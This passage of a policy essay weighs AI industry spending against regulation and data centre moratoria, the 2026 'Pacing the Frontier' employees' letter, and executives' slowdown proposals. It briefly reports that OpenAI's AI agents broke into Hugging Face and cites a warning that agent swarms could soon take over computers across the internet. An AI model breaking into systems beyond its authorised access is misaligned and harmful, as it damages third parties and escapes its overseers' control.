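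The same test would imply, absurdly, that the industry is indifferent to regulation. Leading the Future, the industry's main fund for opposing regulation, started with $140 million, according to Brookings. That is about two cents for every $100 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Political influence costs so much less than chips that even a company that feared regulation would spend only a small share of its revenue on it.

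Low spending on the backlash has other possible explanations:

- A company may find concessions cheaper than a campaign, and pay for them out of its construction budget.
- Developers and utilities may bear the legal and political costs.
- Advertising may not work, because so few voters trust the heads of technology companies.
- A project cancelled today may not leave a company short of computing power for two or three years, so managers may not have felt the loss yet.

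Companies may also see local opposition as one of several obstacles, along with shortages of power and equipment. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Altman warned chipmakers in November that the industry's ability to deploy new data centres has limits. He was telling them not to count on ever larger orders from the same few customers, and does not seem to have singled out protesters.

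Masley was probably right about 2024 and 2025, when a developer could usually find another county. Larger offers to towns would be a better sign of worry than advertising. A serious push by AI companies for laws that take decisions about data centres away from local councils, as a West Virginia law did in 2025, would also be a better sign.

### Political spending on AI regulation

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Brookings reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, each gave it $50 million. These two contributions made up more than two-thirds of its initial funding.

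The fund's campaign against Alex Bores suggests that its donors feared a modest AI law with a real chance of passing more than a moratorium on data centres, which would be more drastic but has little chance. Bores was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, while his main rival, Micah Lasher, supports a national moratorium. Attacking Bores would have made little sense if the fund's managers had considered a construction ban the greater threat. They may have assumed that a moratorium would never pass, or cared mainly about discouraging other legislators from writing AI laws.

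Brookings, by contrast, argues that the industry's donors gave to the fund partly because they knew the local data centre movement could grow until it shaped national AI policy. The fund's stated purpose, to support "pro-AI candidates", is compatible with that. Such candidates would presumably favour both construction and light regulation, so nobody can say exactly how much of the $140 million serves each aim. But the fund began opposing Bores in November 2025, a month before any member of Congress backed a national moratorium.

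The industry's money goes to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic helps fund Public First Action, whose network backs candidates who favour AI safety laws. Employees of several leading AI companies have organised the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations to counter what it describes as billionaires buying elections. By contrast, no AI company appears to have paid for a campaign against data centres.

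### Which laws companies support

OpenAI, one of the companies that fought SB 1047, still opposed direct government regulation of AI models in July 2026, according to Inc. Russia, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI wanted independent industry bodies to check models and their developers instead.

Anthropic's position is closer to that of the state legislators. Amodei publicly opposed the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In a November essay quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with that law should not protect a company from being sued. He also supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts as ways to restrain China.

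Advocates of regulation therefore have powerful allies inside the industry that opponents of construction lack. These allies make a law easier to pass and can tell legislators which rules are practical. But a company may support a law because it already does what the law requires, and the industry's shared resistance to construction limits could mean that those limits would hurt companies more. That wouldn't necessarily make AI safer, though. The industry would also unite against a large tax on chatbot subscriptions, which would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run.

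### The industry's case for leaving data centres alone

AI companies rarely have to argue against moratoria themselves, because think tanks and the White House do it for them. Their main argument is about competition with China. When Hochul announced New York's pause, a White House official told Axios that Democrats wanted to "weaken America's competitive edge over China in the AI race". The administration has been no more receptive to conservative opponents of data centres. A source familiar with it said that nobody in Humans First had any influence there.

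The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours new technology, makes a more careful case in *New York's Data Center Moratorium Risks Slowing America's AI Future* (2026). ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, accepts that residents have reasonable concerns about energy, water and noise. He wants governments to set clear standards on all three quickly, arguing that AI infrastructure "will be built somewhere" and that a freeze would push investment overseas.

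If a ban in one state simply sends data centres to other states, as predicted, the argument about China is weaker against that ban than against a national freeze. If developers leave New York for Ohio, New York loses jobs and tax revenue, but the United States keeps the computing power.

Lost investment is a more solid objection. The R Street Institute warns New York of fewer jobs and lower tax revenues. It also cites a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed more to economic growth in 2025 than information technology did during the dot-com boom. A town that refuses a data centre gives up money, though how much depends on the tax breaks it would have offered. The growth figure is less useful for deciding about AI safety, because investment adds to a country's output when companies spend the money, whether or not the resulting AI is profitable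 or safe.

R Street's third argument is that data centres support smartphones, streaming and websites as well as AI, so restricting them may force companies to offer New Yorkers worse products or charge them extra. A pause of up to a year on large new sites seems unlikely to do this, because New Yorkers can use services run from data centres in Virginia. A long national freeze could raise prices for everyone, including hospitals and small firms with no part in frontier AI. This is a good reason to aim any restriction at the largest AI sites.

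Unlike ControlAI, R Street does not want stricter AI laws in place of a data centre ban. It considers New York's more than 200 pending AI bills part of the problem. Before repeating an argument that data centres are the wrong target, advocates should check what its author would target instead.

### The employees' letter

AI company employees showed their unease most clearly on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories ask the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

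In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs call for an international effort to create ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the signatories are asking for preparation, not a slowdown now. The letter does not mention data centres or chips.

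Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of how many staff had signed by that evening:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is probably too high, because the staff count seems to cover only its AI laboratory, while the signatories may work elsewhere in the company. These are small minorities, but they include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy includes Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose departure from Anthropic in September brought PauseAI many volunteers, and shows that nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their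 names.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories want quite different things. OpenAI's Leo Gao thinks companies must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but considers it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, can imagine needing an indefinite ban, while another colleague signed despite opposing any stop. They could agree on the letter because they were asking only for the option to slow down.

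Nate Soares of MIRI thinks they conceded too much to reach that agreement. He objects that the letter opens with AI's potential to improve the future when experts disagree about whether the chance of it destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. He also doubts that better security and oversight could contain machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz finds this too harsh, since a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Other critics dismissed the letter as joining forces with the opponents of data centres, though it never mentions them.

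Employees can put a kind of pressure on AI companies that residents and legislators cannot, because the companies compete for a small number of researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he says, the other companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in believing this, and Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, an advocate who knows people at an AI company may have more influence through them than by going to a planning meeting.

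### What company heads propose

Altman had dismissed the 2023 call for a six-month pause as lacking technical nuance. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI, alarmed by its own agents, also paused training of one of the models involved, which neither protesters nor regulators had got it to do.

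In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, notes that on the same day the company reported that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

Amodei published the most detailed proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that he saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. He now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He gives two reasons for acting quickly. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps:

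1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, in a form that each side can verify.

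Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

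The governments whose help Amodei needs were less enthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That is partly fair, since Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips going to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In October, Altman was still describing three competing proposals for an industry slowdown to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

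In a letter published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three recent state AI safety laws had already urged AI companies to slow down together. They wrote that such coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. This admission supports critics who think the laws are too weak.

By November, Amodei wanted federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. In the essay proposing these principles, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

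Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that competition is making AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and tells investors that its potential market is worth $30 trillion. It is also ahead, so it would benefit from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. Altman himself has said that a slowdown must not shut out competitors or amount to collusion between the leading companies. An elected government could set the limits with less of a conflict of interest. Amodei's five principles would require this, although he would still have helped to write them.

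### Slowing down while building more

The companies that talk about slowing down plan to greatly expand their computing capacity. These figures come from OpenAI's April memo, which described Anthropic's plans in order to show that OpenAI was ahead. The growth rates are based on the assumption that the 2025 figures are for the end of the year.

| Company | Capacity in 2025 | Planned capacity | Implied growth each year |
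|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 30 GW by 2030 | 1.7-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.4 GW | 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027 | 2.2- to 2.4-fold |

OpenAI may build less than it plans. In August the head of Nvidia said OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030, though that figure may not include sites using other companies' chips. Even 12 GW would be more than six times OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

Amodei reconciles the two by defining pacing narrowly. He says it means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training or technical progress. A company could hold back a new model for months of testing while construction continued. It could use the additional chips to serve existing customers or do safety research, both of which need a lot of computing power.

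This is coherent, but it requires a good deal of public trust. A company can move chips from serving customers to training whenever it likes. Before its change of tone, OpenAI wrote in its memo that each new generation of infrastructure "lets us train more capable models". A company that has borrowed billions of dollars for data centres will also find it harder to leave them underused when an evaluator asks for more time.

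The employees say in their letter that no company can slow down alone because its rivals would overtake it. Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably reply that a national freeze on construction would apply to every company at once, so none would have to trust a competitor's promises. The freeze should therefore have some appeal to company heads who want to slow down together. The company heads' best answer is Masley's objection that limits on construction mainly affect customers and let training continue. Amodei would add that a freeze in one country does not bind China.

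Outside evaluators could make the companies' position easier to believe. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord encourages similar arrangements elsewhere. Evaluators with the same access as employees could find out how much of a company's computing power goes to training new models, how much goes to serving customers, and whether the balance shifts as new data centres open. If they published those figures, the public could see whether a company that promised to slow down was doing so.
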